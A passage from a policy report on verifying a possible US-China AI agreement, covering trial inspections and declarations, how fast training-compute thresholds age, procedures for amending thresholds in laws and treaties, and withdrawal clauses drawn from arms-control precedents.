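| Parallel exercises on mock data centres | How often equipment catches staged violations and raises false alarms | Teaching the rival how to evade the equipment | One side reports only its successes |
| Trial declaration | How accurate its own estimates of the rival's sites are | Confirming a site's capacity, or believing a false figure | Declarations repeat public information and queries go unanswered |
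| Trial inspection | Whether inspectors can do their job within the host's limits | Exposing layouts, security systems and trade secrets | The host adds restrictions on the day, or inspectors ask about unrelated work |

**Incident notices.** The two governments have already agreed to set up a channel, so they could start by sending test messages at unannounced times and recording how long replies take. Staffing matters more than equipment. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group with technical, industry and cybersecurity subgroups, and consultations after each incident. Those consultations would give officials practice at answering awkward questions, which they would need later when a declaration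 didn't match a satellite image.

**Exchanged definitions.** Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and another 4 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning, and an agreement requires states to declare runs above 10^25 FLOP. A government that counts both stages gets 1.2 × 10^25 and declares the run, while one that counts only the first stage doesn't declare it and may later be accused of cheating by its rival. To find such differences beforehand, both sides could classify the same 50 invented cases separately and then compare their answers. The unofficial talks used a similar method in Dubai in November 2025, when more than 30 American and Chinese participants worked through scenarios to clarify terms related to "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Bucknall and colleagues warn that states and companies often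 use standard-setting to advance their own interests, so negotiators should work out which of their own sites a definition would cover before accepting it.

The United States and China could run parallel exercises. Each would build a small cluster at home, install the same monitoring equipment, and have one team run forbidden training while another tries to detect it. The United States could use Nvidia chips and China could use Huawei chips, so no restricted chips would have to cross a border. Companies already running technical pilots could supply some of the equipment.

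The exercises would need many staged violations. Equipment that caught 95% of violations would have about a 5% chance of catching 59 in a row, so a perfect score on 59 is reasonable evidence that it catches at least 95% of violations like those. At one staged violation a day, this test would take about two months. Similarly, 59 honest days without a false alarm would suggest a rate below 5% a day, which could still mean 18 false alarms a year. The teams should then exchange their best methods of evasion and try again, because a real cheat would not choose a typical violation. Some of those methods will be too sensitive to share, but if neither side ever admits to beating the equipment, the exercise probably isn't a real test.

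Each side could make a trial declaration of the chips at three data centres that the other already knows about. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. If China declared the equivalent of 60,000, American analysts might conclude that the estimate was 35% too high and adjust their figures for similar sites. The 1988 explosions helped calibrate seismic estimates in the same way. But China could also declare too few chips at Horinger to make analysts underestimate its other sites, so analysts should not adjust their figures until inspectors have counted the chips.

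The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in 1989, more than three years before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature, when they agreed to exchange data on their chemical weapons and visit each other's facilities. American officials later doubted that Russia's figures were complete. It was better for this dispute to arise during a trial than under a treaty, when an incomplete declaration would have been a violation.

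**Trial inspection.** Inspectors could visit one declared site in each country, count a random sample of the chips and leave a recording device there for a week. In the United States, the government could choose a site whose owner had volunteered, so it would not need a warrant. It might still need an export licence, because American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. The Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another, is a useful model for the equipment. Bucknall and colleagues note that its members agree on the sensors and their resolution beforehand. The observed country can inspect the aircraft before it takes off, or insist on supplying its own.

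The host should also install a few undeclared chips and see whether the inspectors find them. Even a perfect result would apply only to declared sites.

Officials could start the first two trials within weeks and run the exercises while still arguing about definitions. Completing all five within two years seems possible if both governments give somebody the authority to run them. Granting that authority may be the hardest part. Asia Society argues that in both countries the officials with authority are not the people who know how to test models. It expects even a loose arrangement of technical exchanges and confidence-building measures to take at least one to two years.

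### Delay and spying

A government might agree to trials because they postpone a decision. The nuclear powers, for example, set off hundreds of explosions during the Group of Scientific Experts' two decades of work. A leader who opposed limits on AI could keep asking for another trial. A state that is behind in AI might also hope that talks will slow its rival. According to Lawder, Bessent said in May that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because America was ahead.

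Trials give a lagging state little help in catching up, because nobody has to pause while they continue. The main harm from delay is that there will be more chips to account for by the time an agreement is reached. Governments can limit the delay by setting an end date for each trial and deciding beforehand what result would justify moving on. If the equipment detects all 59 staged violations by the deadline, politicians will have to justify any claim that it is still untested.

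Spying is a more serious objection, because some supporters present it as a benefit. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argue the dialogue would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this argument too, and the same conversations would give Beijing insight into American laboratories.

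Suspicion of spying has ended this kind of work before. American and Chinese nuclear scientists had little contact for years after the 1949 revolution (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The two countries' weapons laboratories began cooperating in the 1990s, and in 1998 they held a joint demonstration in Beijing of methods for securing nuclear material. The programme collapsed after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets.

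The best protection is to design each trial so that it would be worth running even if the other side came only to collect intelligence. Invented cases and mock data centres contain few real secrets, and a declaration of well-known sites adds little to what satellites already show. An inspection could expose more, so neither government should allow one until the exercises have shown what the equipment reveals. Each side could test this by having a team learn as much as possible about its own mock data centre from the records a rival would receive.

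## Writing rules that can be changed as the technology moves

Even if trials show that inspectors can enforce a limit on training, the limit may not stay useful for long, because each year developers need less compute to build a model with the same abilities. Legal scholars call the general difficulty of keeping law up to date with technology the pacing problem. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it.

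### How fast a compute threshold ages

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 standard tests. They then compared capability with training compute, using the formula

capability = *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *b*.

*k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the developer's methods and data. *k* averaged 0.168 across three families of Llama models, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. A developer that only wanted to match an earlier model could therefore cut its compute by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

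At that rate, a result that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. A run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 after about 1.3 years, assuming the same run time and type of chip. Data centres with fewer than roughly 10,000 chips are hard to recognise by satellite.

The true rate is very uncertain, as this comparison shows:

| Yearly gain | Where the figure comes from | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until a tenth of the chips is enough |
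|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 4.4 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |
| 9-fold | Their estimate for the models with the best methods | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1 year |
| 50-fold | Top of their range | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The slowest rate comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which found that the compute needed to match one early image classifier halved every 16 months. Ho and colleagues' range starts at no gain, and most of the spread comes from *k*. The Llama 3.1 models alone imply a twentyfold gain, which Ho and colleagues distrusted but saw no strong reason to exclude.

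The calculation also assumes that methods improve equally at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large runs more than small ones. In his invented example, a new design makes training 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20. If that is typical, the compute needed would fall more slowly as the runs got smaller. Anyone cheating would also need the best methods, which companies try to keep secret.

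Better chips, by contrast, reduce the number needed for the same computation. About 4,300 of Google's TPUv7 chips, for instance, could replace 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an agreement would have to lower its threshold over time to keep covering the same dangerous abilities.

### Too high and too low at once

A threshold can also become too low as chips get cheaper and ordinary companies cross a line meant for the largest. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, raised this objection in October 2026 to a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. Sacks warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed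 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

Anthropic's figures suggest that much smaller runs can matter. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan, its chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) cites a clarification by co-founder Sam McCandlish that the count includes reinforcement learning, and calls the disclosure very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A reply points out that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them. Even so, a treaty that covered only runs above 10^26 FLOP would have missed most of the models Anthropic released that year.

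The same number can therefore be too low for a legislator who wants to spare small firms and too high for a negotiator who fears a secret project, so a procedure for changing it has to allow both increases and decreases.

Changing a training-compute threshold doesn't address capability gained at inference. Suppose a model solves a certain programming problem once in 20 attempts, and a simple test shows whether an answer works. If the attempts are independent, a user who runs the model 59 times has a 95% chance of getting a correct answer. This requires no further training, so no training threshold applies. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53, California's frontier AI law, counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold. The law doesn't count the compute a finished model uses to answer questions.

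### Letting an agency move the number

Legislatures can let an agency adjust a compute threshold, as California nearly did. *SB 1047*, a 2024 bill on the safety of very large models, started with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, subject to approval by a new nine-member board. If the agency missed the first deadline, the original definition would have stayed in force.

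The bill also covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the agency couldn't lower that figure. If efficiency rose sixfold in a year and prices stayed the same, a developer could then match a $100 million model for about $17 million. The law would not have covered the cheaper model, however low the agency set the FLOP threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

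A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold but gives no agency the power to change it. The state's Department of Technology only recommends changes to the Legislature, with a first report due by 1 January 2027 and another every year, according to *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the factors the department must consider, including similar thresholds elsewhere and whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered. Verification would matter even more in a treaty. If the Legislature acted on a January report by September, the change would normally take effect the following January, and the compute needed for a given result could fall sixfold in that year.

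The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, which brings extra testing and security duties. The European Commission can change that threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by three months. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. The Commission holds this power for five years at a time, and either body can revoke it.

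The Commission can also amend several annexes in this way, such as the list of high-risk uses. But only a new law can change the list of banned practices or the core definitions, including those of "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model". This division is sensible as long as the definitions are broad enough. If the danger came from a group of small models working together, none of them above the threshold, the Commission could lower the threshold but might still be regulating the wrong thing.

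The Act does allow exceptions in individual cases. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, using criteria such as its test results and number of users. A company whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't carry systemic risk, which is the nearest thing to an opt-out in these laws.

### Rules that count something else

A law can also define its scope by company. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although an earlier version set the threshold at $100 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Michigan's House Bill 4668 uses spending instead of compute. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* reports that the bill would cover anyone who had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

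Company-based rules go out of date more slowly, because a rich company remains covered however efficient its methods become. They suit domestic law better than treaties, because a military laboratory has no revenue and a government could easily divide a project among several small firms.

Other proposals limit the share of its compute a company may spend on making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a cut from 66% to 20%. A percentage limit doesn't need updating when chips improve, but efficiency gains still weaken it. This cut would reduce research compute by a factor of 3.3, which sixfold yearly efficiency gains would offset in about eight months. The gains would probably slow, though, since researchers would have less compute for finding them.

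SB 27, a bill that California state senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, combines several of these methods. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill, write in *Analyzing SB 27* that it covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP. It would cap the share of compute these developers use for that research. Mowshowitz (2026), who also endorses the bill, notes in *RTFB* that the government would decide how its limits changed over time.

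SB 27 also contains an if-then rule, which specifies in advance a condition and the duty that follows from it. If a developer changes a model, the developer may not use that model to automate its own AI research for a set period. Nobody has to vote when the condition is met, so an if-then rule can take effect faster than any amendment. It is difficult to choose a condition that measures the danger and leaves little to argue about.

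In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree not to push pretraining loss below certain levels until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objected that the proposal ignores reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. A limit on loss alone might therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

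Tests of the finished model avoid this problem, but they become obsolete too. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best models within years or even months. Developers also have to train a model before they can learn its test results, whereas they can estimate its compute beforehand. It makes sense to use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide what the developer must do next.

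Another possible condition is a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling of speed within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where nothing had changed. Applied to real data, it found that progress sped up 1.95 times in April 2024, just short of the doubling they had set as the threshold for an alarm. Such a signal is good enough to justify calling a meeting, but it shouldn't automatically change a rule.

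Legislators can also give a law an expiry date, which forces them to reconsider it. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws on AI model development for three years after it passed, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Three years is a long time for rules on model development, because the compute needed for a given result would fall by a factor of 216 if it fell sixfold each year.

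### How treaties change their own rules

Each country has to ratify an ordinary treaty amendment. Treaty drafters have avoided this in several ways, mostly by putting technical details in an annex with its own amendment procedure.

| Procedure | Who decides, and by what vote | How fast | Who can opt out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, full amendment | A special conference: a majority of all members with none against, then ratification by every state that voted yes | Usually years | Nobody once it is in force, but any member can block it |
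| Chemical Weapons Convention, technical change | The Executive Council recommends it, and it passes if no member objects within 90 days. Otherwise the members' conference decides, by two-thirds if it can't reach consensus | In force 180 days after notice of approval | Nobody |
| Montreal Protocol, adjustment | A meeting of the parties: consensus, or two-thirds including majorities of both developing and developed countries | In force six months after notice | Nobody |
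| Montreal Protocol, amendment | A two-thirds vote if consensus fails, then ratification | 26 months for the 2016 amendment | Any state that doesn't ratify |
| New START, technical change to its protocol | A joint commission: both governments must agree | As soon as they agree | Neither is bound without its consent |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, review conference | All members, by consensus in practice | Every five years | Everyone, since its conclusions don't amend the treaty |
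| New START, expiry | Both governments, which could extend the treaty by up to five years | Ten years, then the extension | Either could refuse to extend |

After the 2018 poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury with a Novichok nerve agent, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of such chemicals to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, and Russia made its own proposal. The members' conference approved additions from both sides by consensus in November 2019, and they took effect in June 2020. This was the first time members had added chemicals to the lists.

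Adding Novichoks to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists took about 20 months from the first proposal, which is quick for a treaty with 193 members. If the compute needed for a given AI result fell sixfold a year, it would fall about twentyfold in that time. The delay mattered less for chemicals because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list. Novichok weapons were already illegal, so the additions mainly changed what states had to declare. An AI agreement could copy this by pairing a broad prohibition with an adjustable threshold for declarations. The prohibition would be hard to verify by itself, but a state couldn't claim that a dangerous project was legal just because it was small.

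The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is the best precedent for changing a numerical limit quickly. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a nearly complete phase-out in developed countries by 1996, without a new treaty. Expert panels report at least every four years, so governments don't start their meetings by arguing about the science. However, industry had also found substitutes for CFCs, while AI developers have none for compute.

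An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol can only change the limits on gases that the protocol already covers. To restrict HFCs, which had replaced many of the older chemicals, the parties had to adopt an amendment in 2016, and it binds only the states that ratify it. Similarly, an AI agreement could let officials make technical changes, such as lowering the threshold on training compute, but require an amendment to bring a new part of the industry under the treaty, such as by counting compute used at inference.

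Review conferences and expiry dates put more pressure on politicians but make the outcome less certain. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences in 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed document, and the treaty continued unchanged. When New START expired in February 2026, its limits ended too.

Most of these voting rules wouldn't help two rivals. If the United States and China were the only parties, a two-thirds majority would require both of them, so each could veto any change. The voting rule would then matter less than what happens when they fail to agree.

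### A clause for a compute threshold

Suppose the two countries agree to declare their large training runs to each other. A clause on the threshold might read as follows:

1. Each party declares every training run above the threshold before the run begins. The threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP and counts all the compute behind a model, including reinforcement learning and any earlier model it was built from.
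2. Every six months, a panel with equal numbers of experts from each side estimates how much compute a developer needs to match a reference model that took 10^25 FLOP when the treaty was signed.
3. Once a year, each party may call an extra review if a published model matches the reference model but took less than a third of the latest threshold to train.
4. The two governments have 30 days after a review to agree on a new threshold. If they don't agree, the threshold falls by half.
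5. No review may change the threshold by more than a factor of 3. Lowering it below 10^24 FLOP requires an amendment that both countries ratify.
6. A change takes effect after 60 days and applies to runs already under way.

These numbers are based on the efficiency estimates. A sixfold yearly gain is about 2.4-fold every six months, so a maximum change of threefold leaves some room. Two such changes a year could keep up with a ninefold gain. The extra review is there in case progress is faster. If efficiency improved fiftyfold a year, someone could match the reference model with a third of the compute in three or four months, before the first scheduled review.

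The threshold can't go below 10^24 FLOP without ratification because inspectors couldn't enforce a lower one. To be confident that a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would take at least a year, they would have to account for all but about 79 of a country's H100s. If the threshold fell sixfold a year, it would reach this minimum within about two years. The governments would then have to decide whether to limit something else, such as research or the total stock of chips. A clause like this gives them time to prepare for that decision but can't keep a compute threshold workable indefinitely.

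### Deadlock, abuse and democratic control

If the threshold stayed the same whenever a review failed, a state that wanted looser rules could get them by refusing to agree. After three failed reviews, the threshold would be about 15 times too high. If it were automatically halved after each failed review, it would be only 1.8 times too high, so the state would gain much less by stalling.

Halving could also overshoot. If efficiency hadn't improved at all, three failed reviews would leave the threshold at an eighth of what it should be. A state that wanted stricter rules would also have a reason to stall the reviews. This is tolerable for declarations, because the main drawback is that companies report more runs and reveal more about their schedules. It would be much harder to defend for a ban, because it would outlaw harmless work that nobody had decided to prohibit. Governments that wanted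 to ban large runs should probably choose a smaller automatic step.

A state could abuse the extra reviews to ask about its rival's methods, so the clause accepts only published models as evidence and only one request a year from each side. But a state that discovered a far more efficient method would keep it secret, and the panel, looking only at published models, would set the threshold too high. Outsiders can be wrong even about models that are on sale. Kaplan says public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high, and the panel would repeat such errors unless developers had to report their figures confidentially.

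Experts chosen by governments may also take instructions from them. If the American and Chinese halves of the panel disagreed, the governments would have no common estimate, and the default would probably apply. The panel could reduce this risk by publishing its method before the first review and having each side retrain the reference model with current techniques. Retraining it would take 10^25 FLOP or less, which is up to a month on 10,000 H100s, and either government could afford that.

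The clause also lets a few officials change a legal duty within 90 days of a review. The EU addresses this problem by letting legislators object before a change takes effect, but that approach doesn't transfer easily to the United States. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't cancel an executive decision by its own vote. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto.

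American courts may not enforce the new number either. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that a decision on pesticide exemptions, which the Montreal Protocol's members made after the United States had ratified the treaty, was not binding American law. The court warned that letting an international body make such law would raise constitutional problems.

Congress would therefore have to set its conditions in advance. The law implementing the treaty could authorise the Commerce Department to set the threshold anywhere between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, changing it by no more than a factor of 3 at a time, and require it to explain each change to Congress. Companies could challenge any change outside those limits in court. The Senate took a similar approach when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. The president had to submit full amendments to the Senate, but technical changes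 could go ahead without a vote.

Legislators would also need to see the panel's estimates to judge whether officials were using their power well. But if the estimates were published, every other government and company would learn how cheap it had become to build a powerful model, though probably not how to build one. A reasonable compromise is to publish the new threshold and the reasons for it, and show the estimates only to the committees that oversee the treaty.

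## Deciding when to commit and how to keep a way out

A government could train inspectors, test them with a rival government and draft adjustable rules without limiting AI. Eventually it has to decide whether to accept a limit, and before signing an agreement it will want to know how it could withdraw.

### Prepare now, regulate later

Winter and Bullock call their approach to the timing "radical optionality". They want governments to build up information, staff and legal authority now, and to hold back heavy rules until it becomes clear that they are needed. That would leave a government able to choose among several effective policies later. The argument rests on four assumptions:

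- Transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as agriculture or industry did, may arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to handle its benefits and risks.
- Such a powerful technology, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight.
- Building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

The matter is urgent because preparation takes a long time. A government has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share information, and pass laws flexible enough to last. Winter and Bullock argue that a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. Past lead times have ranged from less than seven months, for the American missile inspection agency, to three years, for inspectors' access to private chemical plants.

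### What a late start costs

Suppose that the capacity takes three years to build and costs $140 million a year, which would pay for the Institute for Progress's proposed CAISSI budget and the 160 inspectors and escorts in the earlier example. Suppose also that each year in which the government needs this capacity and lacks it costs the country $50 billion. (The $50 billion is invented.)

| When the need becomes obvious | Loss if the government starts now | Loss if it waits until then | Saved by starting now |
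|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $150 billion | $150 billion | Nothing |
| In one year | $100 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion |
| In three years | None | $150 billion | $150 billion |
| Never | None | None | Nothing, and the government has wasted $420 million |

If there is a 5% chance that the need appears in three years and a 95% chance that it never does, starting now costs $420 million and saves $7.5 billion on average. Starting now would be worth the cost even if the chance were only 0.3%.

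Winter and Bullock use the same odds and say that a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the spending "a thousand times over". In this example, the benefit is about 18 times the cost. For it to be 1,000 times the cost, the loss would have to be $8.4 trillion, roughly 7% of what the world produces in a year. A loss that large isn't absurd for a technology comparable to the Industrial Revolution, but their view that governments should spend almost without limit depends on it. Their view also depends on the agency being useful. If the agency prevented only a twentieth of the $150 billion loss, the average saving would be $375 million, which is less than the cost.

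The case for starting today also assumes that the government will get less than three years' warning. If it had ten years' warning, it could wait seven years and save almost $1 billion.

### Leaving AI to the market

Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer favour "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing laws and let industry set its own standards. Their best example is nuclear power. Winter and Bullock accept that heavy regulation made nuclear power uncompetitive, and that the resulting air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. A regulator with new powers may also look for reasons to use them.

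Winter and Bullock reply that almost no one would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, and that the case for leaving AI alone usually tacitly assumes that AI will not become that powerful. They also think an unprepared government is more likely to regulate harshly and badly when it acts. They are less reassuring about abuse. They rely on legislators to supervise the agencies, and they leave wider emergency powers out of their programme because a government could use them against its opponents. If AI progress stalled, the libertarians would be right, and the new agencies would have wasted some public money.

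### Setting limits now

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that takes the opposite view. It would immediately ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a government that waits may act only after someone has trained a dangerous one. Inspectors would then have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which is much more intrusive. In the meantime, chips would spread, and governments might start building secret data centres.

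Waiting also makes a limit on training harder to verify, because training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues assume that training becomes three times as efficient each year, half the rate that Ho and colleagues estimate. Even at that slower rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 3,700 after three years of preparation, too few for satellites to find reliably. This is probably the most serious weakness in Winter and Bullock's argument that waiting keeps options open, because a verifiable limit on training is itself an option, and it gets harder to use every year.

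Winter and Bullock answer that a treaty banning frontier development has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, and Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not exist yet. Winter and Bullock also think a ban would be bad policy, because AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, new technologies have usually done more good than harm, and authoritarian states would carry on if democracies stopped. The last point is a good objection to an American ban but a much weaker one to a treaty designed to bind China as well. The two camps largely agree on what to do first. The steps Scher and colleagues list for now include tracking chips, recruiting verification experts and having the government assess models.

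Much of the remaining disagreement comes from different forecasts of AI progress. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for AI automating AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. A government that started in January 2027 and spent three years building its capacity before committing would be ready in 2030, which is too late if the early dates are right. But if progress takes decades, a ban in 2027 would give up years of benefits for little extra safety.

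Early dates would cause problems for a treaty too, because it also needs inspectors. But the draft treaty has a cruder fallback, which requires owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify. Confirming that a chip is off takes far less skill than checking a training run.

### Deciding when to use the powers

Bullock (2026) restated the case for optionality in a short article that July. A reader commented that deciding when to exercise the option is the harder problem, and Bullock concedes in the article that people may not agree on when regulation has become necessary. Winter and Bullock recommend if-then rules, but they don't say which condition should trigger heavy regulation. At most, they say it could be necessary once transformative AI is imminent and serious risks to the public are appearing. Judging whether transformative AI is imminent requires a forecast, so people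 whose forecasts differ will also disagree about whether that condition has been met.

A trigger also has to allow for the government's own delays. If passing a law and agreeing terms with a rival would take 18 months, even with trained inspectors ready, a warning sign that appeared a year before the danger would come six months too late. Governments that choose to wait should probably agree on the trigger now, before anyone knows whose project it would stop, and set a date by which they will decide even if the trigger has not been met.

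### Why each side wants a different exit

States sign treaties more readily when they can leave later. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) treats a treaty's end date as insurance against unpredictable events. Koremenos argues that states use fixed terms more when they are more uncertain and more averse to risk, and less when such terms are burdensome. Tests on a random sample of treaties supported this. *The Continent of International Law*, also by Koremenos, reports that end dates and withdrawal clauses are both typical of treaties.

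But if a state can easily leave an agreement, its promise is worth less to the others. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, points out that a state has less reason to invest in complying if it fears its partners may quit. If leaving is too hard, states may refuse to join or may break the treaty. Omitting the exit clause doesn't solve the problem. As Helfer explains in *Terminating Treaties*, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties then allows withdrawal only if the parties intended it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires 12 months' notice. Some states have left such treaties without giving that notice.

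Shifts in power make the conflict worse. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state that expects to grow stronger gives up more by accepting a costly exit. A government that expects its AI companies to pull ahead will therefore want an agreement that is easy to leave, and its rival has good reason to refuse one.

Gan's model shows how notice can help. If one state announces that it is leaving and the other restarts at the same time, both drop from the 2.5 of a mutual pause to the 1.0 of an open race, so neither has a reason to leave unless its circumstances change. Leaving pays only if the departing state's head start gives it a better than 68% chance of the 3.2 that a lone advance is worth. The length of that head start is

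head start = time the other state needs to restart − warning it receives.

If one state withdraws with four months' notice and the other needs six months to restart, the withdrawing state has a two-month lead. That is long enough for two training runs of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s.

A very long notice period is also dangerous, because it could keep members from leaving in time to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a case where such a country acquires enough chips to compete and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so Finke recommends four months' notice. This is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) studied in *Exit, No Exit*. They also found that treaties tend to require longer notice when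 the main problem is cheating, as it would be here.

The outsider thus sets a maximum for the notice period, and the members' restart time sets a minimum. If restarting takes six months and the outsider needs only four, no notice period meets both limits. The members would then have to restart faster or keep chips away from the outsider.

The draft treaty requires 12 months' notice before a state withdraws. During that time, the departing state must give up its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. Even after it leaves, other members could use force to stop it from developing superintelligence. These terms would reassure the states that stayed, but a government that worries about being trapped might never join.

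### How states left the INF and Open Skies treaties

The INF Treaty had no end date. Either side could leave with six months' notice if it explained which extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. On 2 February 2019, the United States gave notice and immediately suspended its obligations, citing Russia's breach. Russia suspended its own obligations the same day. The treaty ended on 2 August, and on 18 August the United States tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned.

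The Americans could move so quickly because the treaty had banned producing and flight-testing such missiles but not researching them, and the Pentagon had begun research in 2017. The missile was also a version of the Tomahawk, which the navy already used. If the American accusation was correct, Russia resumed banned work years before the treaty ended and gave no notice. Withdrawal clauses provide warning only when a state leaves openly, so they can't replace inspections.

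The Open Skies Treaty also required six months' notice, but a departing state did not have to give a reason. The other members had to hold a conference 30 to 60 days after the notice. The United States gave notice in May 2020, complaining that Russia had restricted flights over some areas, and left that November. Russia left in December 2021. The treaty limited no weapons, so leaving it did not free either country to resume prohibited work. Its members lost information, and those without good satellites of their own lost the most.

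The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a state to give three months' notice before withdrawing, but North Korea found a loophole. It gave notice in 1993 and suspended it one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and claimed that it needed to wait only one more day. An AI treaty should therefore require a state that suspends or cancels its notice to restart the full notice period if it later decides to withdraw.

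### How soon prohibited work could resume

Suppose a departing state has 100,000 H100s doing permitted work and has already prepared the code and data for a forbidden training run. It could probably switch the chips over within days and finish a run of 10^26 FLOP a month later. The times below are rough estimates for such a state.

| Way to keep room | When prohibited work could resume | Warning to the other side |
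|---|---|---|
| Short term, such as five years | Within days of expiry | Everyone knows the date, but a refusal to renew may come at the last moment |
| Phased duties | Immediately, if the limit has not yet begun. Otherwise, when the exit rules allow | A missed step, such as turning away the first inspectors |
| Suspension after a breach | The same day | None, unless the treaty requires a waiting period |
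| Notice of withdrawal | Within days of the end of the notice, so after about 4 months in Finke's proposal and 12 in the draft treaty | The whole notice period |
| Research allowed below the limit | Within days of a lawful exit, instead of the months needed to rebuild a team | Only what the exit rules provide, because the research itself is legal |
| Shared equipment in a third country | After 4 to 12 months to build a replacement site, or longer if the state must also replace the chips | Immediate if the state tries to remove equipment. Satellites may also see a large new site |

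Under the draft treaty's notice rule, the state in this example would have no large clusters left to switch over, so it would need far longer than 12 months.

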